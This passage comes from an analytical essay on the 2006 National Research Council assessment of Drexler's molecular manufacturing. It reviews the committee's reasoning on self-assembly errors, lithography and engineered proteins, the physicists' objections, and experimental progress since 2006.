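In his closing remarks, Drexler claimed that "a large weight of evidence" showed large-scale molecular manufacturing was feasible, and described that evidence as detailed quantitative analysis. He was the only witness with a case for the whole system, and it consisted of calculations. The laboratory work covered separate pieces: Eigler had moved atoms, Montemagno had modified proteins, and Schafmeister had made molecules. Much of the remaining argument rested on analogies with quantum computers, private spaceflight or Greek myths, which mainly reflected the speaker's existing optimism.

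Nobody reported an experiment in which a molecular tool of Drexler's kind carried out one reaction and then repeated it with a measured error rate. The committee later said that the lack of experimental demonstrations made the idea difficult to evaluate. Drexler's supporters could reply that the government had not paid for any. Requicha, who was not there to defend Drexler, told the committee that the NNI's funding panels were "extremely conservative" and that scientists with risky ideas had to go to the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA. But one of Keiper's readers wrote that he did not know of anyone who had proposed such an experimental programme. Members discussed obtaining the research proposals the government had rejected, which would have been a good way to find out whether anyone had.

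The dispatches also don't describe any witness independently checking *Nanosystems*. An expert could have worked out whether one of Drexler's proposed reactions would run at the speed and reliability he claimed. Smalley was not on the agenda or the attendance list, and Keiper did not report anyone else raising his point about the short list of reliable reactions.

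## What did the 2006 report conclude, and by what reasoning?

The National Research Council published the feasibility study as chapter 5 of *A Matter of Size*. The chapter has about nine pages of text, with less than two on Drexler's proposal. The committee answered yes to the question in the 2003 Act, with a limit on how complicated the products could be. It then reviewed two fields in which researchers were learning to control single atoms and molecules, and finally declined to predict how well molecular manufacturing would eventually perform.

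### What self-assembly can make

The committee defined self-assembly very broadly, as any process in which random motion lets matter settle into a stable pattern. This definition included water freezing into plain ice crystals in a cooling bucket or into snowflakes in a turbulent cloud.

The committee distinguished materials from devices, which have parts that do different jobs. A lump of brass is a material, while a brass door lock with its knob and latch is a device. Likewise, a silicon wafer is a material and a transistor is a device.

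The committee concluded that molecular self-assembly was "certainly feasible" for materials, the easy half of the question. Manufacturers already made semi-permeable membranes this way, and the committee also counted quenching metals, growing crystals and linking small molecules into polymers as self-assembly. Because this definition is broad enough to include a blacksmith's quenching of a blade, Congress can't have learned much from the answer.

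The committee had less evidence on devices. Its example was sensors for medical diagnosis, which companies built "with the aid of" self-assembly, presumably along with other steps. For more complicated structures, engineers can change conditions such as temperature while the process runs (directed self-assembly) or confine the molecules within a pattern (templated self-assembly). The committee judged devices feasible too, but was vague about how complicated they could be. Its conclusions refer to materials and devices "of moderate complexity", while in the summary of the whole report the National Research Council endorsed self-assembly only for "simple" ones. The Council did not define either term.

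### Why errors set a limit

The committee doubted that self-assembly could go much further because the process cannot correct mistakes. Even if each joining of two parts is very reliable, a product with more parts has more chances to go wrong, and beyond some level of complexity almost every copy will contain a serious error.

The committee gave no figures, but a calculation with invented ones shows how steeply the yield, meaning the share of products that come out right, falls as the number of joinings grows. Suppose each joining fails independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the product. The yield is then (1 − p)^N for a product that needs N joinings. If p is one in a million, the yield is about 37 percent for a product with a million joinings and about 0.005 percent, or one in 22,000, for a product with ten million.

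The same formula explains why self-assembly works so well for small things. A bacterial ribosome assembles from about 55 proteins. Even if one protein in a thousand were added incorrectly, about 95 percent of the ribosomes would have no errors.

The committee explained in a footnote why the error rate cannot simply be reduced to zero. The random motion that brings the right parts together also brings the wrong ones together, and some of them stick. By statistical physics, the odds of a wrong fit against a right one are roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the extra energy of the wrong fit, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. An error rate of one in a million requires an E of about 14 kT, which at room temperature is roughly a tenth of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond.

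Designers can increase the energy penalty for a wrong fit, E, by using only a few kinds of very different parts, though this restricts what they can build. They can also reduce errors by cooling the mixture. If E stayed the same, cooling from 27°C to 7°C would reduce the error rate from one in a million to about one in 2.7 million. But cooling slows assembly, and the committee warned that the process quickly becomes too slow to be useful.

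A better remedy is to catch mistakes along the way. Suppose a factory first makes blocks of 1,000 parts, at the same error rate of one in a million. About one block in a thousand will be faulty. If the factory tests every block perfectly, throws out the bad ones and joins 10,000 good blocks into a product of ten million parts, the yield of that last stage is about 99 percent, compared with 0.005 percent without testing. This assumes that large blocks join as reliably as small parts and that the factory can detect every fault in a block of a thousand molecules, which may be the harder problem.

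The committee noted that factories and living cells sort and purify components between stages and restrict how parts can move, so that fewer wrong combinations occur. It concluded that making very complex objects reliably would generally require more than simple self-assembly. It acknowledged that people don't usually count these more elaborate processes as self-assembly.

This argument is sound, and it partly favours Drexler, because a tool that holds a molecule in position is an extreme way of restricting how parts move. But errors still multiply with guided placement. If tools placed the 5 × 10²² atoms in a gram of carbon with only one mistake in every 10¹⁵ placements, the gram would still contain about 50 million misplaced atoms. Molecular manufacturing would therefore also need either error correction or products that work despite some faults.

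### The argument from chip making

The committee next looked at lithography, which chip makers use to print circuits. A machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive polymer. Chemical development then turns the polymer into a stencil for etching the pattern into the silicon. Engineers call this "top-down" manufacturing because it removes material from a larger piece. Self-assembly and molecular manufacturing are "bottom-up" because they put small pieces together.

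When the committee was writing, the newest chip factories could make wires 90 nanometres wide. Manufacturers were equipping the first 65-nanometre factories and developing 45- and 32-nanometre processes. A few specialised manufacturers used slower tools, such as electron beam writers, that could draw features of 5 to 10 nanometres.

Researchers with scanning probe systems had got down to single atoms. Most of their experiments involved metal atoms on very smooth metal surfaces, where the bonds are weak and the structures survive only at extremely low temperatures. The committee found a few that were closer to what Drexler had in mind, because they involved strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons:

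- In 2000 S. W. Hla and co-workers used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to bring about every step of a simple organic reaction.
- In the 1990s J. W. Lyding's group at the University of Illinois covered a silicon surface with a single layer of hydrogen atoms and removed chosen atoms with an electric current from the tip. Other chemicals could then react at the bare spots while the remaining hydrogen protected the rest. The pattern was stable at room temperature and above.
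- Scientists associated with an Australian quantum computing project used Lyding's method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal.

These experiments are good evidence that people can choose where a reaction happens, down to the atom, but much weaker evidence that a molecular factory could be built. In Lyding's method, the tip only removes hydrogen, and ordinary chemical reactions then build the structure. None of the three groups built a solid object by placing one piece after another. The committee also pointed out that chemists had prepared the flat silicon, the hydrogen layer and the sharp tip by simple bottom-up processes, and that nearly all practical manufacturing mixes bottom-up and top-down methods.

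The committee concluded from this that there was "no fundamental physical barrier" to lithography at the scale of atoms, though it saw a "vast gulf" between these slow, difficult experiments and a working chip factory. In the chapter's only dated forecast, it estimated that industry would reach atomic-scale lithography in about 40 years if the smallest feature in mass production kept halving about every five years.

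The committee did not show its calculation, but the figure is easy to reproduce. At five years per halving, forty years allows eight halvings, which would take 90 nanometres down to 0.35, about the distance between neighbouring atoms in many solids. This would put atomic-scale lithography in the mid-2040s. The date depends heavily on the assumed pace, since eight halvings at seven years each would take 56 years.

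The committee made this forecast conditional. Silicon transistors would stop working before they shrank to the size of a few atoms, so chip makers might have no reason to keep miniaturizing unless someone invented a device that benefited from being so small. Even if the forecast came true, it would not settle the question about molecular manufacturing, since printing a pattern on a surface falls far short of building an arbitrary three-dimensional object.

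The committee seemed more hopeful about combining methods. In a 2005 experiment, a polymer formed nanometre-scale patterns that aligned themselves with larger features made by lithography, producing a working experimental transistor. Some scientists imagined that better versions of this technique could connect molecules to circuits and eventually produce structures as complex as living things.

### The argument from engineered biology

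The committee called its other field nanobiotechnology, the engineering of biological molecules for use outside their natural setting. Most proteins evolved for the mild, watery conditions inside a cell, and the committee described three ways to overcome this limitation.

One option is to use tougher chemistry. Some bacteria live in extreme environments, and some enzymes work at unusually high temperatures and pressures. Engineers could go further by replacing parts of a protein with components that don't occur in nature. The committee's best evidence that this might help manufacturers was the short, rigid molecular chains that Schafmeister had described at the workshop.

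Another is to make a fully synthetic material that does what a biological molecule does. In molecular imprinting, chemists form a polymer around a template molecule, which leaves cavities that fit it. They had used imprinted polymers to separate chemicals, speed up reactions and detect substances. Other researchers had modified natural proteins to recognise poison gas and explosives, and Montemagno's team had built its zinc-controlled motor.

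The last is to shelter the molecule, for example by holding an enzyme in a porous solid that could protect it from damage while a channel let other molecules reach the part that does the chemistry. The committee also mentioned DNA with metal-containing base pairs, which could carry an electrical signal as well as genetic information, and cells that build proteins from amino acids not found in nature.

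One of the committee's points bears on Smalley's claim that enzymes need water. The committee wrote that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis operates in a boundary region with an electric field of more than 20 million volts per metre, not in a watery environment. The committee did not mention Smalley or his argument anywhere in the chapter.

The committee concluded that biological systems could be modified to work "in conditions far outside those of the living cell", and that many biotechnologists therefore expected them to form the basis of many future manufacturing processes. The first claim rests on experiments, but the second reports what people in the field expected, and people are usually optimistic about their own field. None of the modified proteins had built anything to a design, though the evidence gives some support to the protein-first route that Drexler proposed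 in 1981.

### How the committee judged Drexler's proposal

After these two surveys the committee turned to what it called site-specific chemistry on a large scale. It said that "prudent extrapolation" of current research suggested an "amazing future", and that many scientists expected people would eventually be able to build nearly any stable chemical structure from the bottom up. But it still saw a gulf between this and the popular image of machines that turn out computers or buildings at very low cost. It described Drexler's machines as tiny, highly articulated scanning probes, or perhaps as ribosomes that could join many kinds of building block in two or three dimensions.

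The committee wrote that to make large objects, such machines would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect thermodynamic efficiency, meaning they would waste almost no energy. It did not explain why the efficiency had to be so high, and the requirement looks too strict. A machine that wasted one electronvolt for every atom it placed, more than a quarter of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond, would waste about 2.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of carbon. Plenty of ordinary manufacturing uses more energy than that. But if the machine wasted a thousand electronvolts per atom, the electricity bill and the heat would make cheap production impossible.

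The committee acknowledged that *Nanosystems* contained technical arguments that machines could eventually meet all three requirements. It identified no mistakes in them and wrote that they "make use of accepted scientific knowledge". It objected that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory, which made their feasibility hard to evaluate. It quoted Drexler's description of his work in *Nanosystems* as a theoretical analysis of "a class of as-yet unrealizable devices".

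The committee said that such work lay outside the mainstream of science, which looks for new knowledge, and of engineering, which usually designs things that people can build more or less immediately. It suggested that *Nanosystems* might belong to a tradition of visionary engineering, along with Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets and then-current work on space elevators, cables that would reach into orbit, whose designers relied on a carbon nanotube material that did not yet exist.

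The committee's comparison of molecular manufacturing to Tsiolkovsky's rocket paper and the space elevator was fair to Drexler, since both were serious calculations about machines that were out of reach at the time. It was not much help to Congress, because the committee did not suggest how to tell which one molecular manufacturing resembled. The Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, while nobody has built a space elevator.

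The committee's sharpest criticism concerned the difference between designing a structure and building it. Chemists can use a computer to check that a proposed arrangement of atoms would hold together once it existed, but this "does not tell one how to build it". Similarly, a finished stone arch stands by itself, but a half-finished one falls down unless the mason supports it, and a calculation about the finished arch doesn't show what scaffolding the mason needs. The problem applied to Drexler's tools as well as their products, because making the tools required other tools that nobody had. The committee allowed that construction might go "readily" once the right tools existed, but wrote that, for the time being, the arguments in the literature did not amount to a research strategy or a research plan.

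The committee then advised researchers from the relevant fields to work together to identify useful directions that biochemists weren't already pursuing, choose a few basic experiments that were critical to the long-term goal, and outline proof-of-principle studies that would be valuable in their own right. These suggestions are reasonable, but the committee did not name any experiments.

The committee also wrote that most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it too early to try to predict what such systems could ultimately do. It cited no survey or other source for this, so the claim was an impression of professional opinion, though it may well have been true.

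### The finding

In its conclusions, the committee named four things about bottom-up manufacturing systems that "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", even though people could make theoretical calculations about them:

- The range of chemical reaction cycles. A tool in a factory has to pick up a molecule, add it to the product and return to its starting state, over and over. Nobody knew how many different reactions could work this way. This is the same issue as Smalley's complaint about a very short list of reliable reactions.
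- The error rates, which determine how large and complicated a product can be before faults ruin it.
- The speed of operation. Drexler expected a million reactions a second from each tool. At a thousand a second, making a gram of carbon in an hour would take about 14 quadrillion tools instead of 14 trillion.
- The thermodynamic efficiency, which affects the cost of running the machines and how much heat they have to get rid of.

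All four concern what engineers could *eventually* achieve. The committee reasoned that without knowing them, nobody could confidently predict how perfect or complex the products would be. It added that nobody could reliably predict the best research paths to systems that would greatly outperform living things.

The report's argument depends mostly on the distinction between calculating and predicting. A calculation shows how a machine would behave if the assumptions behind it are right. Treating the result as a prediction also requires a reason to trust those assumptions, which the committee thought only experiments could supply. In the report's last sentence, the committee therefore called research funding "most appropriate" when it depended on investigators' ability to produce experimental demonstrations that "link to abstract models and guide long-term vision". This standard would exclude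 investigators who had a design but no experiment, and those whose experiments had no connection to the long-term goal.

The funding advice was not among the six formal recommendations in the National Research Council's summary, which covered subjects such as stable investment, better tracking of spending and safety research. None of the six concerned molecular manufacturing. The committee also used slightly softer wording in the summary, calling the four quantities "difficult to reliably predict" and explaining that it "did not learn of verifiable results of experimentation" that would support a prediction.

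The committee's finding was narrower than either Drexler or Smalley might have wanted. It raised no objection from physics or chemistry to the feasibility of molecular manufacturing in principle, but it did not formally endorse the idea either. It said that the tools needed to build the machines did not exist and that there was no plan for making those tools. Its refusal to predict was mainly about whether the machines would be practical at scale. The committee did not divide the question into these three parts, and a careless reader could easily take "cannot be reliably predicted" as a verdict on all of them.

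### Did the committee answer the House's question?

The committee did not have to carry out the four tasks in the House clause, but those tasks are a useful standard for judging how thoroughly it treated the subject.

| Task in the House clause | What the committee did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the current state of the technology | Described experiments with scanning probes, lithography and modified proteins, but did not go through the designs in *Nanosystems* | Mostly met |
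| Determine the key scientific and technical barriers | Named missing tools, missing demonstrations and the difficulty of scaling up, without details | Partly met |
| Review current and planned research | Cited published results, but did not survey the projects that agencies were funding or planning | Partly met |
| Develop a consensus on feasibility "insofar as possible", with a date and research agenda if feasible | Agreed that performance was unpredictable, gave no date and offered three general suggestions | Met, though only just |

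The committee did best on the last task, which was surprising because the House had allowed for failure. Its 23 members agreed on one text, and the report's appendices contain no dissent. The clause required a commercial date and a research agenda only if the reviewers found molecular manufacturing feasible, and they had not.

The chapter was weakest on barriers. For self-assembly, the committee explained what goes wrong, why the errors accumulate and how engineers can reduce them, but it offered nothing comparable for molecular manufacturing. It did not report Cummings's testimony about thermal motion or say whether it agreed with him. It also left out Smalley's objections, the best-known arguments against the idea. "Error rates" and "range of chemical reaction cycles" are the right headings for a discussion of barriers, but the committee did not specify which reactions were doubtful or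 how low the error rate would have to be.

The review of research had a similar gap, since the chapter contains nothing about the rejected research proposals that members had talked about obtaining.

### What happened to self-replicating machines

The Act listed self-replicating machines and their release into nature as the first two subjects for the safety study. The National Research Council published that study as chapter 4 of the report, but the committee discussed neither subject there. It didn't discuss self-replication in chapter 5 either.

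Chapter 4 is mostly about the health effects of very small particles. The committee described two studies from 2004 in which researchers put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats and found toxic effects unlike those of ordinary fine particles such as carbon black. It reviewed the rules that might apply to such materials, concluded that there was too little data to assess the danger rigorously, and recommended more research. It also advised taking some precautions to protect workers, the public and the environment until the results came in.

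The committee wrote in the preface that it had set aside artificial intelligence and "similar topics popularized in science fiction", and had chosen to address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks". It did not name self-replicating machines there, but presumably meant to include them among those topics.

There is a good practical case for this decision. Workers were already handling nanotubes in 2006, but nobody had a buildable design for a self-replicating nanoscale machine, and it is hard to write a safety standard for a machine without a design. The committee could have answered Congress by saying so in a sentence.

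The committee's actual explanation is harder to defend, because it doesn't fit with chapter 5. The committee had found that nobody could predict what molecular manufacturing systems would be able to do, not that such systems were impossible, so it had no basis for treating the dangers as merely "perceived". It also treated a lack of data on nanoparticles as a reason for research and precautions, but a lack of data on the more distant technologies as a reason to leave them out.

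In chapter 4, the committee mentioned the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up voluntary safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research. In chapter 5, it cited *Engines of Creation*, where Drexler had proposed ways of limiting replicators, but it did not say whether any of his precautions would work.

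## Could the committee have said more, and what have experiments shown since?

The committee had good reason to say in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how well molecular manufacturing would work. Drexler's figures in *Nanosystems* rested on the assumption that machines could carry out a set of chemical reactions that nobody had tried. But the committee could have named this assumption and worked out what would follow if it were true. Scientists have since become much better at placing atoms, folding DNA and designing proteins, but they have not built a machine that performs as Drexler calculated.

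### The figures in *Nanosystems*

Drexler designed a factory that would make a one-kilogram object, about 20 centimetres across, from a solution of small organic molecules in roughly an hour. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have worked on similar designs, describe it in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The factory would also weigh about a kilogram and would have ten stages, each joining pieces from the stage before into larger ones. Drexler pointed out that if every stage joined a thousand pieces into one, ten stages would be enough to build a car from molecules.

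Robot arms about 100 nanometres long and 30 nanometres wide, each made of some 4 million atoms, would do some of the work. At Drexler's figure of a million operations a second, an arm with its supports would need about ten seconds to place its own weight. That rate sounds absurd next to a laboratory microscope. In a 2005 paper that the committee had seen in an earlier version, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology considered a two-kilogram scanning probe microscope placing ten carbon atoms a second. It would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years to place its own weight in carbon. (The paper gives a figure about 20 times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.)

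The arm would be fast mainly because it would be small and have less far to move. If everything stays in proportion, a machine a million times smaller can work a million times faster. Shrinking a 10-centimetre microscope to 100 nanometres would therefore raise its speed from ten operations a second to ten million, ten times what Drexler claimed.

Drexler's estimate of output also had some margin for error. If each arm placed a million atoms a second, the arms needed to place a kilogram of carbon in an hour would weigh only about two grams in total. If the arms were 100 times slower than he estimated, the factory would need 100 times as many, weighing about 230 grams. They would still fit in a one-kilogram factory, though the belts and motors serving them would have to grow too.

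Drexler calculated that an arm might make as few as one mistake in 10¹⁵ operations. He also sketched a much simpler machine, a "minimal assembler" of about 20 million atoms, for which one mistake in 10⁸ operations could be good enough. If each operation placed one atom, about 82 percent of the copies made at that error rate would have no mistakes.

The error rate depends largely on how far heat makes the tip of the arm wobble. If the arm resists sideways pushes like a spring of stiffness s, the mean square distance of the tip from its target, in any one direction, is kT/s, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, the typical wobble is about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the length of a chemical bond. The odds of finding the tip a distance x off target, compared with exactly on target, are e^(−sx²/2kT). For a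 miss of 0.1 nanometres, the odds are about one in 175,000. Doubling the stiffness reduces them to about one in 30 billion, which is why Drexler made his arms short and thick.

Heat is a harder problem for the factory as a whole. Drexler argued that it would waste much less energy than living things do, and he designed a cooling system with branching channels like blood vessels. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, however, Freitas and Merkle call the energy efficiency of their own, simpler assembler "very low" and estimate that it would lose at least 1,112 zeptojoules (1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules) for every carbon atom it placed. A factory with the same losses would use about 15 kilowatt-hours to make a kilogram of carbon. To finish in an hour, a machine the size of a kitchen appliance would have to get rid of as much heat as five electric kettles give off. Over a day, it would have to get rid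 of only about 650 watts. The committee listed speed and efficiency as separate unknowns, but a factory that wastes energy would have to run slowly.

### How Drexler reached them

Drexler's method is usually called exploratory engineering, though he used the term "theoretical applied science" in *Nanosystems*. An exploratory engineer uses well-established physics to design something nobody can build yet. The aim is to show that at least one design would work, so the engineer does not have to find the best one and can make up for missing details by leaving wide margins. For example, if a crude design for a bridge across a river would hold ten times the expected traffic even with poor steel, you can be fairly confident that a bridge is possible, although nobody has drawn up detailed plans or opened a steelworks.

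Drexler discussed this method in an appendix to *Nanosystems*, and it deserved more attention than the committee gave it. The committee complained that his work fitted neither ordinary science nor ordinary engineering, but Drexler had said much the same and had explained how he thought such work should be judged.

However, the method has a serious weakness. A wide margin protects against misjudging the size of a known effect, such as estimating friction at a tenth of its real value, but it helps much less when a necessary step turns out not to exist or when a problem affects every alternative design at once.

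### Simulations and experiments up to 2006

Most of the evidence about the tools came from computer calculations. In 1991 Merkle and colleagues analysed a tool for pulling a hydrogen atom off a surface. Its tip was a pair of carbon atoms with an unpaired electron, which would bind strongly to the hydrogen. Freitas and Merkle later studied a tool for placing two carbon atoms at a time on diamond. According to a commenter on *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, the work took more than five years of computer time, and the tool might have put the carbon in the right place about 20 percent of the time. If that figure is right, ten correct placements in a row would happen about once in ten million tries. Drexler and Damian Allis published a design for another carbon-placing tool in 2005, using more advanced calculations.

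The experiment that best supports Drexler's case came from Osaka University. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues gently pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope, a scanning probe that measures forces, against a cold silicon surface. They lifted out a single chosen silicon atom and also put a single atom into a vacancy. They applied no voltage, so the process was purely mechanical. Strong covalent bonds hold silicon atoms to their neighbours, so the experiment showed that a tool can break and form such bonds by force at a chosen site.

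The committee did not cite this experiment, although it was closer to Drexler's idea than the hydrogen removal described in the chapter, which used an electric current from the tip rather than mechanical force. The Osaka result was strong evidence that single bonds could be controlled mechanically. It was only weak evidence for a molecular factory, because the researchers had not designed the end of their tip atom by atom or used it to build anything up in layers.

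Protein designers had also made progress. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues at the University of Washington designed a 93-unit protein with a shape not known in nature. When they made it, its structure matched the design to within about 0.12 nanometres on average. Drexler had counted on this sort of ability in 1981. The committee discussed modified natural proteins at length but did not mention this designed protein.

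### The physicists' objections

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who manipulated single molecules with scanning probes, sent Chris Phoenix eight pages of criticism in late 2004. Their correspondence grew to 56 pages, and Jones published it on 26 January 2005, two weeks before the committee's workshop. Phoenix spoke at the workshop, but the chapter's notes do not cite the exchange.

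Moriarty focused on Freitas's plan for making a first tool. Freitas wanted to fix a tool molecule to a surface and grow diamond over it in the shape of an upside-down pyramid. The pyramid would serve as a handle, with the tool molecule at its point. Moriarty objected that researchers had grown diamond from seed molecules but had not produced the shape Freitas needed. Freitas's second plan was to press a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and let it stick, but he admitted that this would give poor control over how the molecule attached.

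Moriarty was also frustrated with Drexler. By Moriarty's account, when he questioned a particular reaction in *Nanosystems*, Drexler replied that engineers could simply choose another one. Drexler also thought critics who wanted an early demonstration were like people asking for a moon rock before anyone had a rocket. Moriarty answered that *Nanosystems* mentions tip-based chemistry as a possible first stage, so it was fair to ask how that stage would work.

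Drexler's reply is good if the possible reactions succeed or fail independently. If 20 reactions each have a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that all 20 fail is less than one in a thousand. But Moriarty argued that the reactions share several requirements. The surface must have almost no stray unpaired electrons, the atoms must stay where the tool places them, and the bonds must point in fixed directions. Few materials meet all of these conditions, so one obstacle could rule out many reactions at once. In Soft Machines, Moriarty said he expected a limited number of steps to work on hydrogen-covered diamond or silicon, but he did not think this would lead to machines able to handle most of chemistry.

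They also disagreed about a diagram in *Nanosystems*, in which two tools approach a molecule at right angles and remove a hydrogen atom from it. Moriarty said that real tips were much too blunt, and that even a tip with a radius of one nanometre would get in the way of the other tool. Hal Finney, a reader of the blog Soft Machines, answered there that Drexler was describing a mature factory and had never claimed that anyone could perform the reaction with existing tips. Finney was right about the diagram's purpose, but that means it does not help to show how to make the first tools.

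Phoenix preferred a broad definition of mechanosynthesis because researchers could switch to another approach if one failed. Jones thought this was reasonable for a scientist willing to go wherever the experiments led, but not for someone committed to building Drexler's diamond machines. He agreed that living cells prove complicated molecular machinery is possible, but said they do not show that a stiff, dry version would work.

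In December 2005, Jones listed his own objections in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. He wrote the list as a set of research questions, and it remains one of the most useful criticisms of *Nanosystems*:

- **Surfaces.** Atoms on a bare surface often rearrange themselves. Experiments had shown that some tiny diamond clusters are more stable with a graphite-like coating, so a gear designed on a computer might change shape once someone made it.
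- **Thermal motion.** Drexler had calculated the wobble at the tip of an arm, but not in a complicated machine whose mountings would wobble too.
- **Friction.** A 1992 simulation by Judith Harrison and colleagues, of diamond surfaces sliding over each other, gave much more friction than the estimates in *Nanosystems*. The extra heat could make parts less stable.
- **The motor.** Drexler's electric motor needed very precise gaps between its parts, and nobody had designed it down to the atom.
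- **The seal.** Stray water or oxygen would damage the machinery, so the factory would have to take in the right molecules and keep out almost everything else. Biological pumps choose between molecules, but they make mistakes.
- **The route.** Drexler wanted to begin with soft machines that work in water and then move on to hard machines that work in a vacuum. Jones could not see how anyone would make the switch.

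Drexler's supporters had answers to some of these. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle treat thermal motion as a design problem that sufficiently stiff parts can solve. *Nanosystems* argues, in a passage quoted in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, that a gas molecule hitting a vibrating part is as likely to take energy from it as to give energy to it, so the collisions do not make the part shake harder overall. Both points are correct physics, but they concern single parts, and Jones was asking about whole machines. In the last chapter of *Nanosystems*, Drexler had sketched a series of stages between soft and hard machines, but without a detailed design for any of them.

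Freitas and Merkle's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008) replied to a later article by Jones, calling several of his points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Their group, the Nanofactory Collaboration, included his and Moriarty's criticisms in its list of unsolved problems, which it described as almost certainly incomplete. This seems like the right attitude to the objections. Jones and Moriarty had not shown that the machines were impossible, but they had made it hard to maintain, as the Foresight Institute did, that nobody had suggested any flaws in Drexler's analysis. For example, a simulation had contradicted a specific number, the friction estimate.

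### Two weak points in the chapter

The committee claimed, without citing a source, that most researchers thought it was too early to make a prediction. This is hard to reconcile with a comment that Jones, who knew the field well, wrote under his list. He said that very few scientists thought Drexler's proposal had "the remotest chance of working". Scientists who thought it had almost no chance had already made a confident prediction. Jones also conceded that advocates had some justification for scorning scientists who dismissed the idea without reading *Nanosystems*.

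A survey of the whole profession would therefore have mostly measured the reputation of Drexler's ideas. A more useful survey would have asked people who had read the book or worked with scanning probes, with separate questions on whether physics allows the machines, whether there is a route to them, and whether they could run at an industrial scale. The committee could also have left out the sentence on majority opinion, which adds nothing to a finding that rests on the lack of experiments.

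The other weakness is more serious. The committee objected that nobody had demonstrated many of the "key underlying concepts" but did not say which mattered most. Eric K., a software developer with no special knowledge of chemistry, did so in one sentence of a comment on Soft Machines. He wrote that Drexler's work depends on workable positioned reactions for stiff hydrocarbons, and that the rest fails without them.

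He was right that this was the most important assumption. If the friction estimates were too low, engineers might still build a slower factory, and if the motor design failed, they could try another source of power. But without reactions that repeatedly add carbon to a solid at a chosen place, Drexler's factory could not make diamond. Molecular manufacturing in some softer material might still be possible, though it would need different calculations.

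### A finding the committee could have made

The committee could have concluded that if researchers can find a set of positioned reactions that build stiff solids, and each reaction goes wrong no more than about once in 100 million times, then a machine of about 20 million atoms could usually copy itself without a mistake. Nobody has demonstrated such a set of reactions, and calculations on one carbon-placing tool suggest an error rate far too high.

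All the evidence for this finding was public before the workshop. The committee could also have compared Drexler's figures with the performance of molecular machines in living things.

| Quantity | Drexler's claim | What living things can do | What positioned tools had done by 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of reactions | Enough to build diamond-like solids | Ribosomes join 20 kinds of amino acid into chains | Single steps, such as removing and replacing a silicon atom |
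| Errors | One in 10¹⁵, or one in 10⁸ for the minimal assembler | About one in 10⁹ when cells copy DNA and correct the mistakes | No error rate measured over many cycles |
| Speed | A million operations a second | About a million reactions a second for the fastest enzymes, and about 20 for a bacterial ribosome | One atom or molecule at a time, under an operator's control |
| Energy efficiency | Better than living things | Close to 100 percent for the rotary motor that Montemagno's team modified | Not measured |

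The comparison makes Drexler's numbers look less outlandish. Natural machines come close to or exceed several of his requirements, but different machines meet different ones. The fast enzymes repeat one simple reaction on molecules that drift into them, while the ribosome, which can follow instructions, is slow and makes about one mistake in every few thousand steps, and no natural machine builds diamond. Such a table would have shown readers that Drexler's proposal needed a combination of abilities nobody had seen, though no single one of them was miraculous.

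Congress would also have known from the finding what to look for next. Moriarty had proposed a seven-step laboratory sequence that included removing a hydrogen atom and adding carbon in its place. He thought it hopelessly optimistic to expect even a basic version within five years, so success would have been significant. Jones said that if he had to referee a $50 million proposal for molecular manufacturing, he would turn it down, but would offer $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to come back in two years. The committee could have given an answer like this, which would have been no less cautious than its actual one and much more informative.

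### Which reactions have worked since 2006?

The theoretical case became more specific in 2008, when Freitas and Merkle published calculations for nine tools and 65 reaction sequences for building diamond-like structures. They also analysed many of the ways the reactions could go wrong. This partly answered Moriarty's complaint that Drexler had neglected the lowest-level steps, although the nine tools existed only in computer models.

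Experimenters made progress with silicon. In 2011 Moriarty's group used mechanical force to flip pairs of silicon atoms on a surface from one tilt to the other. In 2017 Robert Wolkow's group at the University of Alberta picked up a single hydrogen atom on a microscope tip and bonded it mechanically to a chosen silicon atom. IBM researchers in Zurich did something similar that year. The 2017 experiments are close to mechanosynthesis in Drexler's sense, since the tip carried a reactive atom to a selected place and a covalent bond formed there.

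None of the silicon experiments above involved adding carbon to diamond, which has proved more difficult to work with. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes Moriarty as saying that nobody had carried out even the most basic step, pulling a hydrogen atom from a diamond surface. In Soft Machines' *Debating Radical Nanotechnology*, he blamed the tips more than the microscopes. A microscope can return to the right place on a surface, but its user often does not know the exact arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip.

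Other chemists took a route more like Drexler's early one. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Britain made a ring-shaped molecule that moved along a molecular thread, picking up three amino acids and joining them into a chain. The order of the amino acids on the thread determined their order in the chain, much as RNA determines the order in a protein. But each ring could use its thread only once, because it removed the amino acids as it went. In 2017 the same group made a machine whose arm could swing a molecule between two reaction sites to produce any of four versions of the product.

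Protein designers have made the fastest progress. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, and in 2025 his group reported using AI software to design enzymes for a reaction with several steps. Some worked well, and their structures closely matched the designs. Drexler predicted in 1981 that engineers could design new proteins without first working out how every natural one folds, and he was right. But these enzymes work in water and cut one kind of bond, so they are still far from protein machines that assemble other machines to a plan.

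### Error rates

Wolkow's group reported in 2018 that it could remove hydrogen atoms from silicon automatically and correct mistakes by putting hydrogen back. The group used the technique to make a 192-bit memory that was stable at room temperature. The committee had explained in 2006 that complicated products need some form of error correction, and the group's work was an example of it at the scale of single atoms.

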